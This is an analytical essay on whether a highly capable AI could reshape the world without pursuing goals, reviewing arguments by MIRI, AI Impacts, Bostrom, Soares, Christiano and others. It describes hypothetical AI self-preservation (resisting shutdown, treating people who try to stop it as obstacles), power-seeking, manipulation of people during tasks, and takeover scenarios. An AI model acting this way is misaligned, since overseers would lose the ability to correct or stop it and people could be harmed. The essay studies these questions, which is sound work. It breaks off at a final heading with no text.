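# Whether a capable AI system could have significant world impact without pursuing any particular goal

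## The question and the argument it challenges

The best-known argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe is that very capable systems will pursue goals of some kind, that those goals will probably differ from ours, and that pursuing them will bring the systems into conflict with people over resources and control. Some critics answer that a system could be highly capable, and change the world a great deal, without pursuing any goal. Such a system would be goal-free, meaning that its behaviour as a whole would not be directed towards any particular outcome in the world, even if the system could work out how someone might reach one.

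The question is only interesting if "capable" sets a high bar, because a pocket calculator also has no goals and nobody thinks it answers the argument. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) distinguish human-level general intelligence, which roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, from superintelligence, which outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually everything. They exclude programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because the superhuman skill of such programs covers a single field. The risk argument is mostly about the upper end of this scale.

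### The argument step by step

Different writers cut the argument at different joints. MIRI's *The Problem*, a public statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on the subject for two decades, goes from goal-oriented behaviour to wrong goals to human extinction. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* has three premises ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, and AI Impacts is a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses six, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates in order to criticise them. Put together, they come to roughly this:

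1. People build AI systems that match or beat humans at nearly every task.
2. At least some of those systems pursue goals.
3. The goals differ from what people want, by enough that achieving them would be a disaster.
4. Pursuing the goals gives the systems reason to gather resources, to keep running and to resist correction.
5. The systems are competent enough to win the resulting conflict, and humans lose control of the future or die.

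The possibility of a goal-free system challenges step 2. Such a system is consistent with step 1, since it can be as capable as anyone likes, but steps 3 and 4 don't apply to it. It has no goal that could differ from ours, and no reason to acquire more computers or stay switched on. It could still do harm through accident or misuse, but not in the way this argument describes.

AI Impacts gives three reasons for believing step 2. Goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, so companies will build systems that have it. Training may also produce it even when nobody intends it. Finally, "coherence arguments" may imply that a system with some goal-directedness will tend to acquire more, because inconsistent preferences leave a system worse off. The whole argument assumes that nobody takes special measures against the danger, and AI Impacts describes it as suggestive but not conclusive.

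Carlsmith's version handles goals differently. He claims first that it will become possible and affordable to build AI that is both powerful and agentic (able to plan and act in pursuit of objectives), and second that there will be strong incentives to do so. A powerful system without goals would not contradict the first claim, so a critic would have to use it to challenge the second. How much one such system could count against either version is a separate question that depends on wording like this.

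### What a goal is

Goal pursuit is behaviour that keeps steering towards one outcome and finds new routes when obstacles appear. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which switches to another plan when its first is spoiled and keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, calls this wanting in the behaviourist sense in his post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He uses the phrase to describe outward behaviour and makes no claim about feelings or inner workings.

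One reader of Soares's post objected that a chess program does nothing to stop you if you flip the board over or refuse to make its moves. Both this objection and MIRI's description seem right, because the program steers the position on the board with great persistence but doesn't steer anything outside the game. Whether it has a goal therefore depends on whether we consider only the game or the physical world too. The risk argument concerns the physical world, which includes the people, the power supply and the off switch.

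Goal pursuit also comes in degrees. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, compares a thermostat, a chess engine and a human being, and suggests a test for the low end of the scale. If the thermostat is connected to a cooling unit instead of a heater, the room keeps getting colder, because each fall in temperature makes the thermostat run the cooling unit more. It holds its temperature only while the machinery around it stays the same. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines improving a thermostat's algorithm, letting it control the windows, and continuing to extend it until it buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. The risk argument starts to apply somewhere along that progression, but nobody has shown where.

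A goal can also exist without anyone having written it down. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives as one example a field of study for which no one ever set an aim, although an observer could infer one from what its members do. Such inference has limits because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. For example, someone who walks past a bakery may dislike bread or may think the shop is shut.

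### Final goals, instrumental goals and two theses about them

A final (or terminal) goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues as a means to another goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the online supplement to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky (on the If Anyone Builds It site), gives the example of drivers who are heading to different places but nearly all need to stop for fuel at some point. Reaching the destination is a driver's final goal, and getting fuel is an instrumental one.

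The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where one of his examples is a superintelligence that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis matters at step 3 because it implies that a machine wouldn't automatically have decent aims just because it was clever enough. It gives less support to step 2, since Bostrom doesn't argue that everything intelligent must have a final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a system can have a skill without using it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney calls it a matter of debate, and not at all obvious, whether a system with enough cognitive ability has to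 be an agent.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give a system reason to seek the same means. Tarsney borrows the standard example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Bostrom's list of convergent means includes surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. Step 4 of the argument relies on this thesis.

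Thorstad thinks that the thesis, as Bostrom worded it, conflates the claim that things such as money or power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents will actually pursue those things. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The risk argument requires a stronger claim than either of these, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. So someone can accept that AI systems will have goals and still reject step 4. The possibility of a goal-free system is a different objection, to step 2.

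### Four things that "has no goal" can mean

People who say an AI system has no goal may have quite different systems in mind, and some of these are not goal-free in the sense the objection requires.

The simplest case is a system that only maps inputs to outputs, such as a calculator. Grace imagines an economy in which most of the demand is for systems like the text generator GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which transform inputs in a known way without trying to bring anything about. She also describes a household robot built from an enormous number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough well-chosen rules, it might reliably tidy a house. But no part of it searches for ways to make the house tidy, so there is no reason to expect it to find a new route when something unforeseen blocks the old one. An observer who saw the robot only on ordinary days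 could easily mistake its usual effect, a clean house, for its goal.

A system could also pursue whatever task it is given and then stop. Tarsney describes "language agents" that work this way: a user states an objective, a language model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and adjusts it as feedback arrives. Such a system clearly has a goal during a task but may have none between tasks, so at most it lacks a standing goal of its own. That may still make it much safer. Grace points out that someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time amassing resources to invest in better chess. But a small task doesn't guarantee that the system will stop or use few resources. Bostrom considers an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32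 and that they meet the specification. If checking sacrifices nothing it values and no other action has higher expected value, it never finishes, so something in its design has to make it stop.

A third possibility is a system that can reason about goals without acting on them. It could work out which action would produce the most of some quantity, and do just as well for the opposite quantity. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post said that people can devise plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. Another imagined an oracle, a system that only answers questions, providing a design for a fusion power plant and advice on obtaining the materials and managing the project. This is probably the most important case for the debate, because such a system would have the planning ability that makes goal-pursuing systems dangerous.

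Whether an AI system has goals can depend on what one counts as "the system". Developers often wrap a model in a scaffold, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and carries out what it proposes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes keeping the predicting component non-agentic while a scaffold around it runs searches and database lookups under explicit, audited rules. Another commenter on Soares's post pointed out that a calculator is a tool, but a larger machine that uses the calculator to pursue something is not. A goal-free model can therefore be part of a system that pursues goals, so a claim that something lacks goals means little unless it specifies which components it covers.

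Last, a system's behaviour might be too inconsistent to fit any goal. Grace gives the example of an entity that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. No ranking of the four fruits matches those choices. If the entity notices a problem and decides to value oranges and pears equally, it remains just as inconsistent. But a mildly inconsistent system can still be goal-directed. AI Impacts deliberately counts humans as goal-directed, even though their choices violate the standard axioms, because they still bring about some outcomes rather than others across many situations. To be goal-free in this way, a system would have to act so erratically that it didn't consistently favour any outcomes, and it is unclear what such a system would be useful for.

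The word "incoherent" is also ambiguous here. Researchers have measured the incoherence of AI models as the share of their errors that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a consistent bias. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of that work, faults it for switching between this technical sense and the everyday one. A model can make inconsistent errors and still pursue a goal.

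### What a system was trained for

How developers trained a system does not settle whether it has a goal. The training procedure has an objective. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a numerical reward scores the system's actions, and training adjusts the system to score higher. But Levine warns that the finished system often does not adopt that objective as its own goal, particularly outside the conditions it was trained in.

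Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to pursue keys as well as chests. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. MIRI draws a comparison with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that like sugar and fat.

The way a system was trained doesn't establish whether it has a goal. Developers train a base language model (one that has not yet had the further training that makes it a chat assistant) to predict the next word or word-fragment in a text, which reduces its average prediction error. It doesn't follow that the model tries to reduce that error by making the world's text more predictable, or that it tries to do anything. A system may also have a goal that its developers never intended. Only the trained system's behaviour and internal workings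 can show whether it has one.

### Impact and competition

Impact means a large and lasting difference to the world that would not have occurred without the system, whether or not anything aimed at it. MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. If only such changes counted as impact, a goal-free system could not have any, by definition. Levine mentions content recommenders whose developers measure success by the time users spend on the platform. Material that leaves people angry or misinformed can score well on that measure because it holds their attention. If enough people changed as a result, that would be impact, though nobody had aimed at it.

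Discussions of AI risk often blur two kinds of competition for resources. AI systems compete with one another for computing power, money and users, and they may also compete with humans. The first kind doesn't require any system to have goals. AI Impacts points out that when different parties build different systems, the more successful ones spread, and that safer systems will not necessarily be cheaper or more popular. A goal-free system could lose users simply because they preferred something else. Steps 4 and 5 concern competition between AI systems and humans, which does come from goals in the standard argument. MIRI argues that people depend on matter and energy that a superintelligence could put to other uses, and that people could also threaten it by building a rival. The first kind of competition can affect the second, because if goal-pursuing systems beat goal-free ones in the market,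 those are the systems humans will face.

### Two questions and the people who dispute them

This leaves two separate questions. The first is whether a highly capable goal-free system could exist in principle, even if nobody would build one. The second is practical and asks whether people would build such systems, whether they would stay goal-free in use, and whether they would keep their share of resources alongside systems that pursue goals. Tarsney leaves open whether great cognitive ability requires agency, but thinks people will probably choose to build increasingly agentic systems, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour.

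Yudkowsky and Soares, the most prominent defenders of the standard argument, hold that success at long, hard tasks more or less goes with pursuing goals. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has proposed ways to organise very capable AI without a single goal-pursuing agent at its centre. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has set out the standard argument and a long list of gaps in it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, takes the danger of AI takeover seriously but thinks Soares ties wanting too closely to the ability to do long tasks.

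## What one goal-free system would refute

How much a single goal-free system would refute depends on the wording of step 2, the claim that capable systems will pursue goals. People have put forward at least three versions of it:

- The universal premise: every sufficiently capable system must pursue goals.
- The majority premise: most of the capable systems that people build will pursue goals.
- The at-least-one premise: at least one capable system will pursue a dangerous goal.

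One highly capable goal-free system would refute the universal premise but not the other two. Similarly, the number 2 is an even prime, so not all primes are odd, but nearly all of them are, and odd primes are easy to find.

A convincing account of how a goal-free system could work would refute the universal premise, even if nobody built the system, because that premise is about what must be true. The majority premise is about the systems people actually build, so an unbuilt design doesn't count against it. Examples are weakest against the at-least-one premise, since a thousand harmless systems are compatible with one dangerous one. But that premise assumes more than the others in one respect, because it requires the goal to be dangerous, which is part of step 3.

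### Which version the defenders hold

Some defenders of the risk argument do state the universal premise. In *veedrac's shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, veedrac summarizes the argument in one sentence, which includes the claim that capable systems "necessarily have instrumental goals". That claim is false if a capable system without goals is possible. But veedrac could replace "necessarily" with "usually" and keep much the same kind of argument, because the rest of the sentence is about what is plausible, what tends to happen and what is unlikely.

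In 2022, Katja Grace stated the premise as "any given system is likely to be 'goal-directed'", which is close to the majority premise. The 2024 version from AI Impacts, written mainly by Grace, requires only that at least some superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed. This is easier to defend, but it leaves a gap in the argument, because the last premise is conditional on *most* superhuman systems having bad goals. AI Impacts describes two routes to disaster. One needs only a single system, which becomes far more capable than everyone else and quickly destroys humanity. In the other, AI systems gradually gather power and resources, so the share of them that pursue goals matters a great deal.

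MIRI's position is harder to classify. *The Problem*, first published in February 2025, has as its headline claim that superintelligence is "very likely" to show goal-oriented behaviour, which a single exception wouldn't contradict. But MIRI's main reason for believing this is a nearly universal claim, that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour. If the two were strictly the same, one system that reliably finished long, complicated projects without pursuing anything would refute that claim. MIRI leaves some room for exceptions by calling goal-orientedness "very close to necessary" for such work. Such a system would still weaken what MIRI regards as the deeper reason for its headline claim. It would not affect the shallower reason, that goal-oriented AI is useful and companies are trying to build it.

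In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that an AI could in theory be nothing more than an extension of its user's will, like a screwdriver, which doesn't go on turning screws after you put it down. They think such an AI would be delicate and difficult to make, and that passivity is in tension with usefulness.

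This is an important concession, but the system they describe is not quite goal-free, because an AI that extends its user's will takes on the user's aims. If the user wants a railway built, the AI pursues that goal by continuing to work towards it even after the planning office refuses permission. If the user wants to rule a country, the AI has reason to seek power on the user's behalf. Yudkowsky and Soares have therefore granted only that a capable AI need not have goals *of its own*. A critic needs a further argument to get them to give up the claim that capable systems pursue goals at all.

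### A formal version and a reply

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. People may realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Neither premise includes the claim that a superintelligence will have a goal, since the second is just the orthogonality thesis. A goal-free system therefore doesn't refute the argument as formalised here. It does draw attention to a missing step, since a superintelligence with terrible goals could be possible without anyone building one.

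Müller and Cannon object instead that the premises use "intelligence" in two senses. Escaping human control seems to take general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what else matters. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for what they call instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding good means to a given end. They imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Defenders expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

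They touch on goal-free systems when they consider how a defender might repair the argument. A superintelligence might see that its goals were wrong but lack any motivation to act on the insight, or it might have no motivation at all. They ask whether superintelligence without motivation is possible and whether it would be an existential risk, and leave both questions open. But they point out that a defender who relied on this possibility would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. That seems right, because it hardly matters which goals can accompany intelligence if the system has none.

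In a reply titled *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström maintains that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would lead to, and by that standard switching is nearly always a mistake. Häggström allows for odd exceptions. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI changes its goal, and offer to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does.

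This may answer Müller and Cannon, but it doesn't answer someone who believes in goal-free systems, because the paperclip AI protects a goal it already has. Häggström says he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. A believer in goal-free systems could accept that, since a system's skills might serve the goals of the various people who consult it.

Häggström closes by admitting that his defence would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act accordingly. He doubts this but won't rule it out. He argues that this possibility lowers the probability of catastrophe but not to zero, and because a risk is a nonzero probability that something will go wrong, his conclusion that there is a risk still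 holds.

Someone might think the chance of catastrophe is 20% if capable systems generally pursue goals and 2% if they generally don't. If this person considers the two possibilities equally likely, their overall estimate is 11%. Becoming more confident that capable systems generally don't pursue goals would lower that estimate towards 2%, but not below it.

This defense has a weakness, because almost any conclusion survives criticism if it only has to be more probable than zero. Häggström is aware of the problem, and adds that his own estimate for the next hundred years is similar to the 10% given by the philosopher Toby Ord. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. Good evidence that most capable systems will be goal-free might leave an estimate of 1% or 2% unchanged but make one of 90% very hard to defend.

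### From possible to likely

Critics can also confuse claims about every case with claims about what usually happens. Müller and Cannon mention AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward it is given and cannot revise that reward. AIXI would look like a counterexample if their view were that no highly intelligent system could keep a fixed goal, but it is barely relevant if they mean that the intelligent systems we are likely to get will tend to reconsider their goals.

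The orthogonality thesis has a similar ambiguity. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* contrasts two readings of researcher Stuart Armstrong's version. He apparently meant that very few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but his words are more naturally read as saying that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. A single thought experiment about a clever paperclip-maker can support the first reading but not the second, just as a single thought experiment about a goal-free system can't show that AI will be safe.

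*MIRI's “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution* attacks the probabilistic form of the argument, and it doesn't depend on goal-free systems. In the critic's opening example, someone guesses that a stranger probably has more than a million children, because the number of children is a non-negative 32-bit integer (a whole number a computer can store in 32 binary digits) and almost all such integers are greater than a million. The mistake is to replace a specific fact, that we are counting children, with a vaguer one that follows from it. According to the critic, MIRI does this when it begins with an AI that performs some long and useful task, notes that the AI must behave in goal-directed ways, and then draws conclusions about goal-directed agents in general. An AI that builds football stadiums has to cope with unreliable suppliers and negotiate with planners, but it doesn't follow that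 it has to eliminate people who might threaten it.

One reader replied with a small piece of probability theory. Let *Y* be the class of systems that pursue goals, let *X* be the part of that class that does long, useful tasks, and call a system safe if it doesn't try to eliminate threats. The safe members of *X* are all safe members of *Y*, so

P(*X* | *Y*) ≤ P(safe | *Y*) / P(safe | *X*).

If only 1% of goal-pursuing systems are safe, but half of the useful ones are, then useful systems can make up at most 2% of all goal-pursuing systems. The reader found this implausible, since systems that do long tasks are the standard example of goal pursuit. The critic answered that we should expect a small share, because any list of useful behaviours covers a tiny part of the space of conceivable agents.

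Both may be right, but about different populations. Stadium builders are rare among all the agents that someone could describe mathematically, but systems that do useful work may be the great majority of those that companies pay to develop. The risk argument is about the systems people build, so a defender has to support the majority premise with evidence about how training and use shape those systems, rather than by counting conceivable agents. Another reader offered a reason for worry that does concern real tasks, which is that an AI told to maximise a stadium's income, with no end date, has much more use for power than one told to build a stadium and stop.

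### A thousand systems

The at-least-one premise can look almost certain once there are many systems. As a made-up example, suppose people run 1,000 capable systems, each with a 1% chance of pursuing a dangerous goal. Suppose also that the systems are independent, so learning how one turned out gives no information about the rest. The chance that none of them pursues a dangerous goal is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or roughly 0.00004, so the chance that at least one does is above 99.99%.

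If a critic proved that one of the 1,000 systems is goal-free, the chance that at least one of the others is dangerous would be 99.9956%, down from 99.9957%. Even if 900 were goal-free, the chance would still be about 63%. At least 990 would have to be goal-free to bring it under 10%.

If all 1,000 systems run the same model and that model determines their goals, then either all of them pursue a dangerous goal or none do, and the chance of at least one dangerous system falls to 1%. With ten independent models and a hundred copies of each, it is 9.6%. The average number of dangerous systems is ten in all three cases, but the more systems share a model, the more the dangerous ones are concentrated in a few terrible outcomes instead of spread thinly over nearly every possible outcome.

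The 99.99% figure depends mostly on the assumption that systems fail independently. In practice, one company may run a vast number of copies of one model, and models from different companies have similar training methods and overlapping data. Full dependence is also unrealistic, because copies of a model can behave differently when they have different instructions, tools and memories. If each system has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails would be between 1% and 99.99%, and nobody can narrow that range without knowing how strongly failures are correlated.

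To cause a catastrophe, a dangerous system also has to overcome all resistance. In the independent case, if each dangerous system has one chance in a thousand of doing so, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1%, even though the presence of a dangerous system is practically certain. If each has one chance in ten, the chance of a catastrophe is about 63%. AI Impacts takes a similar view without doing the arithmetic, saying that whether the whole argument succeeds is a quantitative question, not an analytical one. Its list of relevant factors includes how much badly motivated AI there is, how much smarter that AI is than everyone else, and how easily it can cause destruction.

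### What a real example would still change

A goal-free system that actually existed would still be evidence about other systems, even where it refuted nothing outright. Someone might be 90% confident that capability almost always leads to goals, so that 99 in every 100 highly capable systems have them, and give a 10% chance to the view that only half do. If ordinary training then produced a highly capable system that turned out to be goal-free, that result would have been fifty times more likely on the second view, so this person's confidence in the first should drop from 90% to about 15%. If a team had instead worked for years to keep one system free of goals, its success would be weak evidence about what training normally produces.

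A real example would also stop defenders from inferring that a system pursues goals just because it is very capable. They would have to show that companies have strong incentives to build goal-pursuing systems, or that the usual training methods tend to produce them, and evidence could overturn either claim. Safe superintelligence would require getting the system's goals right if capability made goals unavoidable, but people could choose to build a different kind of system if goals are there because people put them there or because of a particular way of training.

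Goal-free systems might also help defend against the others. AI Impacts points out that a dangerous AI should be compared with humans who have the best technology available, including AI that isn't agentic, rather than with unaided humans. A goal-free system that found security flaws, or checked another AI's plans for hidden dangers, could reduce the dangerous system's advantage. It could equally help an attacker, and Müller and Cannon accept that purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. The amount of protection also depends on whether the systems are independent, as the calculation assumed. If 1,000 systems came from many unrelated models, there would be hundreds of harmless ones to help defend against a few dangerous ones, but if they all ran the same dangerous model, there would be no harmless ones to help.

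## Arguments that large effects require goal pursuit

Defenders of the standard argument can cite theorems for step 2, but many rely mainly on informal reasoning that starts from what it takes to finish a difficult task when events don't go to plan.

### Plans too large to write down

Nate Soares made the best-known version of the argument in 2023. AI systems were then poor at long projects, such as large feats of new engineering or writing a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. They also didn't seem to want much, and some people were asking when those who had predicted goal-pursuing AI would admit their mistake. Soares answered that the two observations were more or less the same fact. He argued that the systems lacked wants because they couldn't yet do long tasks, and that they would develop wants as they became able to do them.

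Soares's reasoning can be seen in an example he had used earlier, about experiments in biology. A complete plan written before the first experiment would have to cover each possible result, then each possible result of every follow-up. If every experiment can turn out in ten importantly different ways, a series of twelve has a trillion possible histories. A surprising result may also force a biologist to rethink their basic categories, and the plan would have to include that rethinking for every possible surprise, though almost none of them will happen. A biologist who looks at each result as it comes in only has to work out how to respond to the results they get, so Soares describes a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan.

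Similarly, no chess program could print a list of moves before the game that would reliably beat a strong opponent. Soares concludes that an oracle (a system that only answers questions) has four possible responses to a request for a very difficult plan. It can report that it found none, or it can run out of memory or time. It can produce a plan that involves running another reasoner as events unfold, in which case people need to worry about that reasoner's goals. Or it can request each new observation and reply with a single action, which people may not understand. The system would then be running the project, and calling it an oracle would be falsely reassuring.

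Anything that finishes the task has to deal with obstacles as they arise, and it would rarely reach its original target if each obstacle sent it towards a new one. So it must keep returning to the same target, which is what Soares means by wanting in the behaviourist sense. He says we wouldn't normally describe a blender as wanting to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. His *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes the same ability as steering the future into narrow bands, such as futures in which a particular piece of paper has a cure for cancer printed on it.

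Soares adds, with less argument, that the target needn't be the one the developers intended. He again compares this to evolution. An observer of early humans might have thought they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, until humans invented birth control. (One reader replied that an attentive observer would have known better, since a medical papyrus from about 1850 BCE contains contraceptive recipes.) If a system is very good at getting around obstacles and has the wrong target, it will treat people who try to shut it down as obstacles too.

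The biology example isn't enough to support that last step. A biologist has to keep returning to a research question for the length of a project, but it doesn't follow that they will fight the university when it cancels the project. Soares also qualifies the earlier steps by granting that someone could plausibly cure cancer through an enormous amount of fast trial and error, without a reasoner to adapt the plan as it goes. He doubts that anything so simple could achieve a "pivotal act", meaning an action big enough to end the danger from AI. But curing cancer would itself be a large effect, so his argument doesn't establish that large effects in general require goal pursuit.

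How much a written plan can do also depends on who reads it. Some readers wondered whether a perfect book of chess advice could let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of his generation. One thought the book might contain powerful concepts that no player has come up with, while another thought Carlsen would still win easily, because applying the advice takes calculation and practice. A strong player would presumably get much more out of the same book. An oracle's design for a power station can likewise leave thousands of problems to the engineers who build it, and they will keep adjusting their work to reach the target. This is slower than letting the AI do everything, which gives companies a reason to cut the engineers out. But because engineers can fill this role, Soares has shown at most that some part of the whole arrangement must pursue the goal, and that part could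 be the people.

### A want that changes with the prompt

Paul Christiano agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but thought Soares had overstated the connection between wanting things and long tasks. A system that can work out how to maximize any quantity a user names may be good at predicting which actions lead to which outcomes without wanting any of those outcomes.

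Soares defines wanting so that a language model already wants things if it suggests good strategies for whatever the user asks and revises them when obstacles appear. But the user can then change what the model wants by typing a different prompt. Christiano says that arguments for AI risk depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants or test for it. He thinks Soares uses "want" in two senses. In the first, any system that completes a long task wanted to complete it, by definition, so the link between wanting and completing long tasks is almost automatic. In the second, which is the only alarming one, a system that wants something will undermine tests and safety measures that get in its way.

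Another participant described how an AI might work on a six-month project without having its result as a goal. A human reviewer looks at an hour of the AI's work at a time and rates how useful the actions seem for the project. Training on these ratings rewards actions that look good to the reviewer, so any goal the AI develops is more likely to be taking such actions than bringing about a particular outcome six months later. The participant accepted that this method might produce a less capable system than training on final results. But training on final results is very expensive when each one takes a long time to arrive.

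The same participant pointed out that companies achieve long-run goals even though their core components may not want those goals. Someone objected that the components do have wants, because employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses. This is true, but it seems to support Christiano's side. An engineer who wants a promotion will work hard on a dam, but will probably stop without a struggle if the company cancels the dam and offers the promotion for something else.

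The best answer to Christiano came from a reader who objected to including uncontrollability in the definition of "want". On this view, a suitably prompted model does want things to some degree, and whether people can see and change those wants is a separate question. This seems a sensible division. It also moves much of the disagreement from step 2 of the standard argument to steps 3 and 4, since a goal that users can replace at any time is unlikely to cause a catastrophe unless they choose a catastrophic one.

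Christiano worries instead that a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of training situations is especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably accompanied reward during training. A new prompt wouldn't remove that want. He expects the tendency to grow with general competence, whatever the length of the tasks, and thinks each new model gives us some evidence about it.

### Being able to pursue a goal and having one

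Several of Soares's readers thought he had confused the ability to pursue goals with having a goal. One argued that searching for the best way to achieve something is a useful subroutine but doesn't have to be the program's outermost loop. People can take up almost any project for a while without devoting their lives to it.

Defenders reply that people always have some reason for taking up a project. Someone who works out how to destroy the world in order to answer a question doesn't want to destroy the world, but does want to answer the question or impress whoever asked it. The example therefore shows that people can plan for an outcome without wanting that outcome, which Soares accepts, but not that they can plan without wanting anything at all. This is a good reply about humans, but whether it carries over to AI is disputed, because the critics think a user's request can play the role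 that motives play in a person.

Another reader noticed that many of their own wants come and go without any effort to preserve them, much as a pie business might open when pies are profitable and close when they aren't. Someone replied that the owner of the business probably wants money and status, which are persistent wants. Both descriptions are plausible. If AI systems have only wants that come and go, they would have much less reason to resist correction than Bostrom's list of convergent means suggests.

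A chess engine that ignores an overturned board is the clearest case of planning without wider ambitions. A reader raised this example with Soares as a dilemma. If the engine counts as wanting to win, then knowing that an AI wants something doesn't help us predict how it will behave in the physical world. If it doesn't count, then an AI can make long-term plans without wanting.

A defender could respond that the engine ignores the overturned board only because it models nothing beyond the board. Suppose a programmer adds a position called "the engine has been switched off" and a move that prevents it. If the program scores being switched off as a loss, even a simple search will choose the preventing move. But if being switched off counts as a draw, an engine in a losing position will choose to be switched off. The engine's indifference therefore comes from both what it can represent and how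 it scores outcomes, and a designer might be able to keep that kind of scoring even in a system that models much more of the world.

Holden Karnofsky uses the same example, a chess program, to support the other side. In *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, he says that AI systems will aim for states of the world, only in the sense that a chess program aims for checkmate. He acknowledges that talk of AI goals can sound wacky, but he doesn't mean that machines would have human motives or evil grins. An assistant told to get a great television for a great price, he says, might negotiate with people or even manipulate them. Unlike a chess program's plans, this assistant's plans can involve people. The chess program shows that skilled planning can stay within a narrow domain, but it gives less reason to expect this of assistants that companies build to work in the same world as everybody else.

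### The long tasks of 2026

Soares wrote that it would be a contradiction, "or at least an extreme surprise", for AI to succeed at long tasks without starting to want more. AI has since become far better at long tasks, so it might seem that either he or those who disagreed with him must have been wrong.

A common measure of AI progress is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update from the AI evaluation organisation METR, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about fourteen and a half hours, more than 200 times as long, and the best models now often finish software tasks that would take a person a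 day or more. The longest horizons are rough because METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The models are also much less reliable than the headline number may suggest, since Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls to about an hour if it must succeed 80% of the time.

Soares can cite this as evidence for his view, because a model usually can't finish a day's programming by following a fixed recipe. It has to notice that something has broken, find out why, try another approach and still deliver the program the user requested. Soares described this kind of repeated return to a target. Christiano can also cite it, because the same model will work on a different program if the user types a different request. We can't tell from a model's ability to do a day's work whether it also has an aim that would persist when the prompt changes.

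Soares and Christiano never agreed on what would count as evidence against either view, so each can claim that the result supports his own. Soares said that his point seemed almost tautological. One reader replied that a trivial claim has only trivial consequences, so the case for danger must rest on further assumptions. Christiano asked for an example of a task that AI couldn't do before it wanted things. He suspected that Soares would still be writing the same kind of post after AI had made research and development ten times faster.

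One participant tried to make a testable prediction. They gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that judges in a blind comparison would prefer to a random novel from an American bookshop at least half the time. If so, they were 85% confident that an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Judges could settle the first part, but another participant objected that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like", and that this was almost the whole disagreement.

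Task length may also be a poor measure of what Soares had in mind, because his argument is about surprises, and a fourteen-hour programming task in a tidy environment may contain fewer of them than an hour-long negotiation. To tell the two views apart, we would want to know whether a model works towards the same outcome under different prompts, carries on after the user has dropped the task, and works around people who try to stop it.

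### From a rock to a beaver

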